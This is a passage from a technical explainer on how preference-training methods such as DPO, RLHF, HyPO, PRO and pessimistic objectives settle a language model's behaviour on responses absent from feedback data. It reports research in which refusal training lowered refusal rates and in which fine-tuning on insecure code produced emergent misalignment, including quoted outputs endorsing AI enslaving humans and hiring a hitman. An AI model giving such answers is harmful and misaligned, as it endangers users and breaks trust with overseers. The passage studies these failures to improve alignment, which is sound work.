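RLHF avoids the counterexample if the learned scores have a limit. Suppose they all lie between −R and R. The trained policy must do at least as well on its own objective as the reference policy, whose KL penalty is zero. The penalty it pays, β times its KL divergence, therefore cannot exceed the gain in average score, which is at most 2R. This gives

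KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ 2R/β.

Song and colleagues combine this limit with local coverage. If the average squared error of the reward model is ε, the RLHF policy falls short of the best one by at most a constant times C_local · √ε. The corresponding bound for DPO is a constant times C_global · √ε. C_local is never larger than C_global, so the guarantee for RLHF is never worse and can be much better.

For a language model, bounding C_local may not be much better than bounding C_global. With R = 5 and β = 1, the KL limit is 10. A policy that always answers H has a KL divergence of log 1,000, or 6.9, which is within the limit, so C_local is 1,000, the same as C_global. A limit of 10 would also let a policy give about 9% of its probability to a response whose reference probability is 10⁻⁵⁰. Song and colleagues recognize that a bounded KL divergence still allows enormous density ratios, and they assume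 a moderate C_local. The exact RLHF solution gives a tighter limit on the probability of H, 0.068, because it uses the limit on H's score directly.

The error term is also an average over the reference policy's responses. An error of 5 on H alone contributes only 25 × 0.001 = 0.025 to the average squared error. A reward model can therefore look accurate on data from the reference policy and still be badly wrong about H.

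### A penalty on unlabeled responses

DPO could stay closer to the reference policy if its training included responses from outside the log, even without ratings. Song and colleagues built hybrid preference optimization (HyPO) on this idea. At each step, HyPO computes the DPO loss on a batch of logged pairs and samples new responses from the current model to estimate its KL divergence from the reference policy. The update lowers the DPO loss plus λ times that divergence. HyPO needs no ratings of the new responses and uses no reward model.

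In the medicine example, when λ is very small, the ratio of A to B stays at 4.09, and the optimal policy is the one with the lowest KL divergence among all policies with that ratio. That policy gives H a probability of 0.0011. A penalty with very little weight therefore reduces the identified set from nearly the whole interval to a single value.

Song and colleagues tested HyPO on a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries, using two sizes of Pythia, an older open model. GPT-4 judged how often each model's summaries won.

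| Model | Method | Win rate | KL divergence from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

On Llama 3 8B Instruct, HyPO had a length-adjusted win rate of 30.7% on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, against 28.4% for DPO and 26.0% for the model before training. On MT-Bench, another chat benchmark, DPO lowered the average score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO barely changed it (8.09). HyPO still did worse than PPO at summarizing. Song and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model might generalize better, a benefit their theory does not cover.

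The lower KL divergence means the model stayed closer to the reference policy. That is a good sign for uncovered responses only if the reference policy handled them well.

### Likelihood underdetermination

Guo, Li and Chen call the missing constraint *likelihood underdetermination*. If the log-probabilities of the winner and the loser both shift by the same amount, the DPO loss does not change. To locate the cause, Guo and colleagues rewrite the loss for unlimited data as the sum of two parts, which has the same gradient as the original:

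optimizer = −β · average of s(y) · log π(y)

regularizer = ½ · average of KL(fair coin ‖ coin that lands heads with probability σ(f(y₁) − f(y₂)))

The score s(y) is the probability that y beats a random response from the same source, minus one half. If A and B are equally common in the log, and a response paired with itself counts as a tie, A scores 0.116 and B scores −0.116. The optimizer raises the probability of responses with positive scores and lowers the probability of the others. The regularizer, which does not use preferences, is zero only when every response in the average has the same implicit reward. If the average includes all possible responses, the regularizer therefore pulls the whole policy toward the reference policy.

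In practice, developers compute both parts from logged pairs, so the regularizer contains only the difference between A and B. Halving the probabilities of both changes neither this difference nor the optimizer, where the two scores cancel. The loss therefore doesn't penalize the change, and the freed probability can go to H. If the regularizer also included pairs of H with A and B, it would penalize moving probability to H. Developers can include such pairs without asking anyone to judge H, because the regularizer doesn't need preferences.

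Guo and colleagues prove what happens with the complete regularizer, provided that an optimal policy exists. Every response without labels ends up with the same ratio to its reference probability:

π*(y)/π_ref(y) = C for every unlabeled response

The ratio is above C for responses with positive scores and below C for those with negative scores. The rule gives unlabeled responses a ratio of C, the same as labeled responses that score zero, which are the ones judges found average.

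Computing the complete regularizer would require going through every possible response. To avoid this, Guo and colleagues propose proximalized preference optimization (PRO), which merges all the unlabeled responses to a prompt into one *hyper response*. Its probability is 1 minus the total probability of the labeled responses, so the model does not have to generate anything new. For preference pairs, one version of PRO is equivalent to running DPO on the feedback log after adding made-up ties between the hyper response and every labeled response.

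We can calculate the effect of these ties in the medicine example, where H is the only unlabeled response. Suppose H makes up half of the responses in the augmented data, A and B make up a quarter each, and β is 1. The trained policy gives A a probability of 0.705, B 0.294 and H 0.00093, so C is 0.93. The implied win rate of A over B falls from 73% to 61%, because both are now also trained to tie with H. As the share of H in the augmented data shrinks toward zero, the win rate returns to 73% and the probability of H approaches 0.00081. As with HyPO, any weight above zero determines the policy, but at a share of exactly zero, H could again have any probability from 0 to just below 1.

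This convention determines the policy but provides no evidence about H. It would give the same ratio to an unseen answer far better than A. H's final probability also depends on the reference policy. If H had started at 0.2 instead of 0.001, a ratio near 1 would leave it near 0.2.

Guo and colleagues acknowledge a further limitation of the hyper response, which fixes the total probability of the unlabeled responses but not how that total is divided. If both H and a harmless answer G were unlabeled, the loss would allow all of their combined probability to go to H. They reply that nearly all unseen responses start with such low probabilities that moderate increases hardly matter. This is reasonable for a single string. But a few labeled strings are usually a tiny part of what a language model can write, so the hyper response contains almost all of the model's behavior, including every wording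 of H.

PRO still did well in their experiments. When they trained Pythia 6.9B on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues with β = 0.1, the DPO model's responses became much longer during training and won less often, while the PRO model's length and win rate stayed about the same. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback and reported each method's best result over a range of β. PRO scored 6.06 on MT-Bench against 5.52 for DPO, and 29.0% against 19.2% on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. DPO was slightly ahead on ARC, a set of science questions, with 61.8% against 61.3%. These results suggest that the convention is a sensible default for common prompts, but the benchmarks do not measure how often either model gives rare and dangerous answers.

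### Choosing among the conventions

*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a model with three responses, where training on one comparison can lower the probability of both compared responses and raise that of the third. The paper suggests a simpler way to close the gap: keep the combined probability of the compared pair constant, so that the third response's probability doesn't change.

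Asadi and colleagues study a family of such constraints. They apply a function that always increases, or always decreases, to the probabilities of the winner and the loser, and keep the sum of the two results at its reference value. They prove that this always raises the winner's probability and lowers the loser's. If the function is the logarithm, the product of the two probabilities stays constant. That is impossible in the medicine example, because a product of 0.6 × 0.399 and a ratio of 4.09 would require probabilities of 0.99 for A and 0.24 for B, which add up to more than 1. Long texts have much smaller probabilities, so this conflict would rarely arise there, and Asadi and colleagues use a penalty instead of a strict rule.

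With β = 1, the approaches compare as follows:

| Approach | Probability of H | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| DPO alone | 0 to just below 1 | Nothing |
| RLHF with a limited score | 0.0000033 to 0.068 | A limit on the score of H |
| Constant total for A and B | 0.0010 | The reference policy |
| HyPO with a very small penalty | 0.0011 | Lowest KL divergence |
| PRO with H as half of the augmented data | 0.0009 | Made-up ties |

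The last three agree closely because the reference policy gave H a probability of 0.001 and all three stay near it. Their agreement is not evidence that 0.001 is a good value. It may be far too high if H is a dangerous answer, or far too low if H is an excellent one.

### When responses share parameters

The calculations so far treat each response's probability as separately adjustable. A real network computes all of them from the same parameters, so training on A and B also changes the probability of H. Parameter sharing can shrink the set of policies that minimize the loss, sometimes to a single policy.

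Song and colleagues show this with 100 artificial responses, each described by 16 numerical features. The policy was a function of these features, and the log contained 10,000 comparisons among the first 50 responses, which did not include the best one. Because the features of those 50 responses varied in all 16 dimensions, the comparisons were enough to learn each feature's weight and predict the rewards of the other responses. Both DPO and reinforcement learning raised the probability of the best response, while the average probability of the logged winners that the researchers tracked fell. A fall in the probability of preferred responses can therefore be a good sign. In a second test, the 500 responses had no shared features and the log covered half of them. DPO raised the average probability of the other half, even though the log did not constrain their rewards.

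The first test works because the true reward is a function of the same features. Gopalan and colleagues give an example where it is not. Three responses have rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the policy has a single parameter θ. The probabilities are proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so raising the first lowers the second. Suppose almost all the comparisons are between the first response and the third. The first usually wins, so DPO raises θ, which makes the second response, the best of the three, less likely. With β = 10 and only these comparisons, the second response's probability falls from 33.3% to 30.1%, and the average reward falls from 2 to 1.97. The loss now has a single minimizer, but it is worse than the starting policy.

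Gopalan and colleagues prove that this can happen even with unlimited, error-free comparisons of every pair, if some pairs are much more common than others. Like any Bradley-Terry fit, DPO gives common pairs more weight, and it can choose only among the reward functions that the policy can express. So a unique answer for an uncovered response is only as reliable as the assumption built into the network.

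In a large model, many parameter changes can alter other responses without affecting the compared pairs, so the set of minimizers can remain large. No one seems to have published a derivation of sharp bounds on the behavior of a preference-trained language model. The intervals for H combine two separate literatures, partial identification and the theory of preference training.

As in a reward model with shared features, training on comparisons of safe and dangerous answers to other prompts can lower the probability of H, provided the network represents the danger of those answers in the same way as the danger of H.

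## What decides the behavior that the data leave open?

Comparisons of A with B allow the probability of H to be anywhere from 0 to just below 1, but a network trained on them gives H a single probability. Something other than the feedback must determine where in that range the probability falls. The candidates are the starting model, the softmax function, the parameters that responses share, and the order and length of training.

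### What one training step does to an unseen response

Training lowers the loss by gradient descent, which changes the network's parameters in many small steps. Kim and colleagues worked out how one step of DPO changes the probability of each response. The step makes a response more likely if its true win rate in the log is higher than the win rate the current policy implies, and less likely if the true rate is lower. If the response isn't in the log, its probability stays the same.

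At the start of training, the policy equals the reference policy and all implied win rates are 50%. Since A really wins 73% of the time, the theorem predicts that A will rise, B will fall, and H will stay at 0.001.

Their own experiment contradicts the prediction for unseen responses. For each of 64 prompts, they collected a winner, a loser, an unrelated response, and a copy of the winner with a few synonyms or punctuation changes. They took one gradient step on a single pair. As predicted, the winner became more likely, the loser became less likely, and the unrelated response barely changed. But the edited copy also became more likely, although it wasn't in the training pair either. When they took one step on all the pairs together, many of the winners became less likely.

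The full formula for a small step shows which assumption fails:

change in f(y) ≈ α · sum over logged responses z of m(z) · gap(z) · ⟨∇f(z), ∇f(y)⟩

Here f is the implicit reward, α is the step size, m(z) is how often z appears in the log, and gap(z) is z's true win rate minus its implied win rate. The gradient ∇f(y) lists how strongly each parameter affects f(y). The inner product ⟨∇f(z), ∇f(y)⟩ is large when changing the same parameters moves f(z) and f(y) in the same direction.

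The proof keeps only the term in which z is y itself. For an unseen response that term is zero, so the theorem predicts no change. In effect, the proof assumes that a step aimed at one response doesn't affect any other, which is roughly true for unrelated texts but false for paraphrases. The change in H's probability therefore depends on how closely the network's gradient for H resembles its gradients for A and B.

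### The softmax

Even if each response had its own score and shared no parameters with the others, H's probability would still change, because the softmax makes all the probabilities add up to 1. Training on A and B would raise A's score, lower B's by the same amount, and leave H's unchanged. Because A starts out more likely than B, the sum of the exponentiated scores would grow and H's probability would fall. If B had started out more likely, H's probability would have risen at first.

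With β = 1, training ends with H at a probability of 0.00081, the same value that PRO approaches as the weight of its made-up ties goes to zero. So gradient descent can settle on a single policy without any penalty or convention, because it starts at the reference policy and stops when it reaches the minimum.

Longer responses bring in another effect. Once the winner and the loser differ by a word, their later tokens follow different text. Training pushes down the loser's later tokens, and the winner provides no matching push up in the same place. Consider one such position with four possible tokens:

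| Token | Probability before the step | Change in log probability |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 60% | +0.15 |
| Second | 30% | −0.15 |
| Third | 9% | −0.36 |
| Loser's token | 1% | −1.44 |

The last column assumes a small step and is in units of the step size. The step raises the scores of the other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most likely of them gains the most. After the softmax, it is the only token whose probability has risen.

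Researchers call this the *squeezing effect*. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) notes that such downward pushes also occur in machine unlearning and in some reinforcement learning methods. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) studies models that process images and text, and attributes the effect there to losers that are already easy to reject but that DPO can still push down too hard. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that several patterns from a simple version of the problem, much like the table above, also appear when developers fine-tune real language models.

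Squeezing tends to make rare responses rarer, which helps if H is rare and the model's most likely response is safe. If the most likely response is harmful, lowering the probability of another response can make the harmful one even more likely.

### Likelihood displacement

Several groups noticed in 2024 that DPO often lowers the probability of the preferred responses as well as the rejected ones. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this *likelihood displacement* and asked where the lost probability goes.

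Some of the fall in the winners' log probability may be unavoidable. The average change in log probability over responses drawn from the reference policy equals −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is never positive. If developers have already trained the reference policy to imitate the winners, the winners' average log probability has to fall. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes a version of this argument in which the fall is inevitable. Song and colleagues object that the reference policy usually resembles the source of both responses in a pair, not just the winners. In that case, the winners' log probability can rise if the losers' falls by more.

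Razin and colleagues call the displacement benign if the probability goes to responses as good as the preferred response, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones. They showed that both can happen with a single prompt and one-word answers. The prompt asked the model whether it agreed with a statement. They first fine-tuned each model to give the preferred word, then ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt, and averaged the results over ten runs.

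| Model | Training pair | Winner's probability, before and at its lowest | Some of the words that gained most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 99% → 3% | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 98% → 39% | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 85% → 1% | "Yes" |

In the last row, training a model to prefer one way of disagreeing over another made it agree.

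Their theory attributes this to the vectors that a network uses to represent words. Training raises a word's score if its vector lines up with the winner's vector minus the loser's, and lowers it if the vector points the opposite way. Suppose, as a simplification, that each vector is a single number on a scale from disagreement to agreement, with "Never" at −3, "No" at −2 and "Yes" at 2. If "No" is the winner and "Never" the loser, the difference is +1, which points toward agreement. Training then raises the score of "Yes" and lowers the scores of "No" and "Never", with "Never" falling further. The gap between winner and loser widens, so the loss falls, even though the model has moved toward the wrong answer.

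The same thing could happen in the medicine example if the network adjusts all three responses through one shared feature. B lies between A and H if that feature is accuracy, but A lies between B and H if it is how confident the answer sounds.

| Shared feature | Values for A, B and H | Probability of H, β = 1 | Probability of H, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (separate scores) | – | 0.00081 | 0.000011 |
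| Accuracy | 1, 0, −1 | 0.00018 | 3.4 × 10⁻¹² |
| Confidence | 0, −1, 1 | 0.0036 | 0.97 |

For a given β, all three policies reach the same minimal loss on the same comparisons. If A beats B because A is accurate, but the network learns to predict that users prefer confident answers, then with β = 0.1 the model will almost always give the dangerous answer.

The length of training also matters. When each pair has only one judgment, the gap between A and B keeps growing until the developer stops training. With the confidence feature, H overtakes A once the log odds of A over B have risen by 6.4, so stopping early would leave H rare.

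### Refusals that became rarer

Razin and colleagues also looked for displacement in a realistic safety task. They tried to make Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests, refuse more of them. Each model wrote two responses to each prompt from SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests, and a judge model labeled the responses as refusals or non-refusals. The researchers marked refusals as preferred over non-refusals and used a reward model to choose between two responses of the same type. They held out 15% of the data for testing and ran DPO on the rest.

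On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar drops on the test prompts. The usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness doesn't explain this, because the training didn't reward helpfulness.

The likely cause is that both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. These pairs teach the model to prefer one refusal to another, such as "No" over "Never", but provide no direct evidence about compliance. The logged responses came from the models themselves, so using a model's own responses does not prevent the problem. Training only on pairs of refusals lowered the refusal rate, as did training only on pairs of non-refusals.

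As a remedy, Razin and colleagues proposed removing pairs whose two responses look too similar to the network. They measure this with the *centered hidden embedding similarity*, or CHES, score:

CHES = ⟨S⁺, S⁻⟩ − ‖S⁺‖²

S⁺ is the sum of the network's internal vectors as it reads through the winner, and S⁻ is the same sum for the loser. A higher score should mean more displacement. To check, they ranked the pairs in two general preference datasets by score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. On UltraFeedback, the higher a group's scores, the more the winners' log probability fell, without exception. In the lowest-scoring groups, the winners became more likely. The number of edits separating the two texts did not predict displacement.

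In the refusal task, the researchers adjusted the score for length and kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores. The refusal rate then rose instead of falling. Adding a loss term that directly rewards imitating the winners also raised the refusal rate, but by less. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well as keeping 5%, but the refusal rate fell again when they kept more.

The pairs with low scores tended to contain one refusal and one non-refusal, so the filter may work partly by keeping comparisons that are informative about compliance. In the medicine example, the filter would have no comparisons with H to keep.

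The models were small by current standards, and the effect of DPO depends on the data. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has often improved general instruction following, which suggests that displacement is frequently benign in that setting. They also say it is hard to predict in general what kind of response will gain probability.

### Finding a good response outside the log

Shared parameters can also lead training to a better response than any in the log. Song and colleagues illustrate this with three responses, each described by two features: y₁ = [1, 0], y₂ = [½, ½] and y₃ = [0, 1]. The log compares only y₁ and y₂. The reward and the policy's scores are each weighted sums of these features.

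With weights of 1 and 10, the rewards of y₁, y₂ and y₃ are 1, 5.5 and 10. (The paper prints the weights in the opposite order, which would make the unseen y₃ the worst response instead of the best.) If the reference policy gives each response a third of the probability and β = 1, the policy that fits the comparisons gives y₃ 98.9%. y₂ wins 98.9% of its comparisons with y₁, but its probability falls from 33% to 1.1%, a displacement the developer wants because y₃ has a higher reward.

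This works because moving from y₂ to y₃ changes the features in the same way as moving from y₁ to y₂. The comparisons show that moving from y₁ to y₂ raises the reward by 4.5, so with a linear reward, moving from y₂ to y₃ must also raise it by 4.5.

Song and colleagues state the condition as coverage of the feature space, meaning that the logged responses must vary in every direction that the policy's responses use. Comparisons give information only about differences in reward, so for preference data, the feature difference between the unseen response and a logged one must be a linear combination of the differences between compared responses. A fourth response with features [1, 1] would fail this test. The features of y₁ and y₂ span the plane, but comparing them gives no information about that response's reward relative to theirs.

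The true reward must also be linear in these features for responses outside the log. If y₃ had a hidden flaw that made its true reward −10, the log would be identical, and the trained policy would still give y₃ a probability of 98.9%.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses, provides a more striking case of extrapolation. It raises a similar question because the examples cover a narrow task and leave the model's behavior elsewhere open. But it doesn't use preference pairs, so the results don't show how often DPO or RLHF would lead a model to extrapolate in the same way.

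Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw the response didn't mention. The trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on held-out tasks. But it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, which the researchers call *emergent misalignment*. For example, it said that AI should enslave humans, and it suggested that a user who was tired of her husband hire a hitman. On a selected set of such questions, a judge model rated 20% of its answers as misaligned, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1.

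In the control experiments, models trained on secure code did not become broadly misaligned, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Changing the requests while keeping the responses identical was enough to change how the model behaved elsewhere.

A model could in principle learn to write insecure code and otherwise behave as before. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by Soligo and colleagues that compared this narrow solution with the general one, in which the model becomes broadly misaligned. That work found the general solution much easier to reach, by measures of efficiency and stability.

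Zhang and colleagues then tested whether a different training schedule would lead to the narrow solution. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice using 29 learning-rate schedules. None gave clearly better behavior on other questions at a similar or lower training loss. How much the model had learned mattered more, and in most cases broad misalignment increased as the training loss fell.

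The starting model also influenced behavior after fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues used the network's internal response to a question before fine-tuning to predict how harmless its answers would be afterwards. Their predictions explained 20% to 50% of the variation, leaving at least half unexplained.

The preference for the general solution may also be less stable than it looks. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a difference in response length explained much of an early result in which a few good examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost at once. After the researchers equalized the lengths without changing the meaning, they could switch models between misaligned and aligned repeatedly, so the order of the data mattered. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) says researchers still disagree about why narrow data generalizes so broadly, and cites evidence that changing the judge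 or threshold substantially shifts the rates measured on the same answers.

### Different seeds, different answers

Training several models on the same data with different random seeds, then comparing their answers, can also show what the data leave open. The *random seed* sets the arbitrary parts of training, such as the initial values of new parameters and the order of the examples. If the data determined an answer, the seed should hardly affect it.

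*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) applied this test to an earlier generation of language models. The researchers pretrained five models that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each one 20 times with different seeds. The resulting models varied substantially in how much they relied on stereotypes as shortcuts.

*Helping or Herding?* (2023) describes a similar pattern in 25 reward models, which were about equally accurate on data like their training data but disagreed on other data. They disagreed more when they came from different pretraining runs than when only the fine-tuning differed, which again points to the starting model. Policies that chose the response with the highest score became closely adapted to the particular reward model they used, which increased the disagreement between reward models.

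In a more recent test, *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten reward models trained on the same preferences scored the same responses to chat, safety and reasoning prompts. The variance of their scores ranged from 3 to 14, with an average above 4, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2. The researchers found that constant shifts between models, which would be harmless, did not account for the disagreement.

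Differences of this size matter for the trained policy. If two reward models differ by 2 on the reward gap between H and A, the odds of H against A in their best RLHF policies differ by a factor of about 7 at β = 1 and nearly 500 million at β = 0.1.

Models that fit the log equally well all belong to the identified set, so the set is at least as wide as the spread between them. It may be much wider, because ten networks with the same design and starting model can share a mistake about H. Their agreement would then reflect what they have in common rather than anything in the log.

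### Does generalization make worst-case bounds irrelevant?

An objection to the bounds for H is that they include policies the loss allows but no training run would produce, such as one that gives H 99% of the time. Networks generalize in fairly regular ways: the probabilities of paraphrases rise and fall together, those of unrelated responses barely change, and training pairs with similar responses cause more displacement than pairs with distinct ones. An engineer who knows these regularities can make a much better prediction than "anywhere from 0 to just below 1".

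This is a fair criticism of using the worst-case bound as a forecast, but a regularity narrows the bound only because it is an additional assumption, like a limit on the reward model's scores. Suppose a developer has trained many models on similar logs and found that training never changed the log odds of an unseen kind of response by more than 2. If the same limit holds for H, its probability after training will be between 0.00014 and 0.0073, a useful range that does not depend on the comparisons of A with B.

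Such an assumption needs its own evidence, and the refusal experiment suggests that the limit is hard to choose. The overall odds of a non-refusal rose by a factor of 3.4 for Gemma and 5.8 for Llama, or 1.2 and 1.8 on the log scale. On that scale, a limit of 2 would have held for both models and a limit of 1 for neither. Before the experiment, most people would probably have assumed that training on refusals could not make refusals rarer.

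Developers can test assumptions about how networks generalize, unlike assumptions about ratings that nobody collected. They can leave a known kind of response out of the log, train a model, and measure how much the probability of that response changes. If the network treats H like the omitted response, the test is informative about the probability of H, but not about how dangerous H is.

A regularity found in one model can also fail to hold in another. Betley and colleagues found that emergent misalignment was nearly absent in weaker recent models. A developer who had tested only those models would have concluded that training on insecure code affects little besides code, which is false for GPT-4o.

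## What does pessimism guarantee, and what does it cost?

If developers don't decide how a policy should handle responses outside the log, the starting model and the way the network generalizes determine how it does. Developers can instead choose a rule in advance. Under the best-studied rule, *pessimism*, they score each policy by the lowest value consistent with the log, then pick the policy with the highest score.

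### Choosing by the worst case

Suppose users rate the accurate answer A at 0.7 on average and the vague answer B at 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, and nobody has rated H. With a large log, pessimism takes three steps:

1. Collect every reward function that fits the log. Here A is worth 0.7, B is worth 0.5, and H could be worth anything from 0 to 1.
2. Score each policy by its lowest value over that set. The value is lowest when H is worth 0, so the score is 0.7 · π(A) + 0.5 · π(B).
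3. Pick the policy with the highest score, which always answers A.

The developer has ruled out H without knowing that it is dangerous.

In a finite log, the ratings of A and B are uncertain too. The usual approach is to give each response a *lower confidence bound*, which is its average rating minus a penalty Γ that grows as the number of ratings falls. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) show in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* that picking the highest average instead can go wrong, because a response with few ratings can have a high average by luck, and picking the highest average tends to select such responses.

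For example, suppose one good response is worth 1 and has 10,000 ratings, while 100 worthless responses have one rating each. If a single rating has a standard deviation of 1, the highest-rated worthless response will average about 2.5, so picking the response with the highest average will almost always pick a worthless one. Pessimism subtracts a margin Γ from each average before comparing them. With Γ = 3.5/√N, where N is the number of ratings, all 101 averages are within Γ of the true values at least 95% of the time. The good response then scores about 0.97, and the highest-rated worthless one about −1.

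When every estimate is within Γ of the truth, a short argument shows how good the chosen response must be compared with any other response a:

true reward of the choice ≥ its estimate − its Γ (the estimate is within Γ of the truth)

≥ estimate of a − Γ(a) (the choice has the highest score)

≥ true reward of a − 2Γ(a) (the estimate of a is also within Γ of the truth)

So the choice is at most 2Γ(a) worse than a, or 0.07 in the example. The number of ratings for the worthless responses does not appear in this limit. For tasks with many steps, Jin and colleagues prove that the loss is at most twice the total of Γ along the path the best policy would take. They call this an "oracle property" because the method does as well as if someone had identified the relevant part of the log in advance. They also prove that no method can improve much on this guarantee in the worst case.

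### Single-policy coverage

The guarantee is useful when the log covers at least one good policy. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, measure how well a log from the reference policy covers a policy π by the average density ratio:

C(π) = average of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), over responses y drawn from π

In the medicine example, C is 1 for the reference policy, 1.7 for a policy that always answers A, and 1,000 for one that always answers H. A method has a *single-policy* guarantee if the amount of data it needs to compete with a policy grows with that policy's own C. Such a method needs only a moderate log to compete with "always A", but about 600 times as many comparisons to compete with "always H". Because the reference policy has the lowest possible C, the learned policy is also never much worse than the reference.

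Methods without pessimism generally need data in proportion to the largest C of any policy they could choose. That C is 1,000 here and astronomically large for text, much like the global coverage that DPO needs. With pessimism, poor coverage of a policy does harm only if the developer hoped to match that policy. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, notes that reliable improvement is impossible without further assumptions if C is infinite for every policy better than the current one.

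### Pessimism with preference pairs

Preferences determine only differences in reward, so a pessimistic method has to compare each policy with a baseline. Without one, every policy would have a very low worst-case value.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, solve this for rewards that are weighted sums of known features. They estimate the weights θ by maximum likelihood, as in step one of RLHF, and then score a response with features φ(y) by

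θ · (φ(y) − v) − c · ‖Σ^(−1/2) (φ(y) − v)‖.

The vector v is a fixed reference point, such as the features of a common response. Σ summarizes how the features differ within the compared pairs, and c shrinks as the log grows. The penalty is large when few compared pairs differ in the direction that separates y from v.

They also construct a case in which maximum likelihood alone fails however large the log is:

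| Response | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 1 | 1 | −0.9 |
| a₂ | 1 | 0 | −1.0 |
| a₃ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a₄ | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

The log compares a₂ with a₃ once, and all its other comparisons are between a₁ and a₂. Although a₂ is worse than a₃, it has a 27% chance of winning their single comparison. If it does, maximum likelihood gives feature 1 a large positive weight and selects a₁ or a₂, each at least 1 worse than a₄. Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at least 0.1 for a log of any size, because additional comparisons of a₁ and a₂ provide no information about feature 1.

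The pessimistic penalty for a₁ and a₂, measured from a₃, does not shrink either, because it depends on that one comparison. The penalty for a₄ shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, even though a₄ never appears in the log, because a₄ differs from a₃ in the same way that a₁ differs from a₂, and judges have compared a₁ and a₂ many times. With enough data, the pessimist therefore selects a₄. As with other feature-based extrapolation, this works only if the reward is linear in the features.

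Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, drop the linear assumption. They keep every reward function whose likelihood is close to the best fit, and then choose the policy that maximizes

the minimum, over the reward functions kept, of (average reward under π − average reward under a reference distribution).

Zhan and colleagues suggest using the logged responses as the reference distribution. In the medicine example, suppose half of these are A and half are B, A is 1 better than B, and no two rewards differ by more than 5. Always answering A then scores 0.5, always answering B scores −0.5, and always answering H scores −4.5. They prove that this method can compete with any policy that the log covers, and that learning from preferences can require more of a log than learning from ratings does. The method's final step is hard to compute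 in general, and running it exactly over all the reward functions a large network can express would take far too much computation.

### From theory to a training loss

One practical shortcut adds a term to DPO that rewards the model for imitating a chosen set of responses. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously*, derive such a term from pessimism. They look for a reward function that fits the comparisons but gives even the best policy little advantage over a baseline. This lowers the rewards of responses that the baseline rarely gives. Rewriting the problem in terms of the policy turns that into

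−βη · average of log π(y|x), over responses y drawn from the baseline,

which is added to the DPO loss. The weight η sets the degree of pessimism.

In the medicine example, if the baseline consists of the logged answers A and B, any positive η makes the optimal probability of H exactly zero, because giving H any probability would lower the likelihood of A and B. If the baseline is the reference policy, the optimal probability of H is 0.001, its starting value. The choice of baseline therefore determines whether the method removes unfamiliar responses or leaves their probabilities unchanged.

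Huang and colleagues object that the known single-policy guarantees for this combined loss need a convexity condition. Roughly, a network that can express two policies must also be able to express every blend of them, and real language models don't meet this condition. They prove that the guarantees can fail without this condition.

### Why replace the KL penalty?

RLHF already penalizes distance from the reference policy, and Zhu and colleagues offer their analysis as a rationale for such penalties. Huang and colleagues argue that the KL divergence is too weak to prevent *overoptimization*, in which a policy's score under the reward model keeps rising while its true quality falls. They show that much of this comes from methods that use the log poorly, though some may be unavoidable because a log can lack the necessary information.

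They replace the KL divergence with one based on the χ² (chi-squared) divergence:

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = ½ · average of (π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) − 1)², over responses y drawn from π_ref

Expanding the square gives ½(C(π) − 1), where C is the coverage measure from above. The penalty therefore depends directly on how poorly a policy is covered, whereas the KL divergence depends only on the logarithm of the density ratio.

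| Policy | Coverage C | KL divergence | χ² divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Always A | 1.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| H half the time, A and B in the DPO ratio | 250 | 2.8 | 125 |
| Always H | 1,000 | 6.9 | 500 |

χ² preference optimization (χPO) applies both penalties together. The best policy then satisfies

β · (ratio + log ratio) = r(x, y) − a constant for the prompt,

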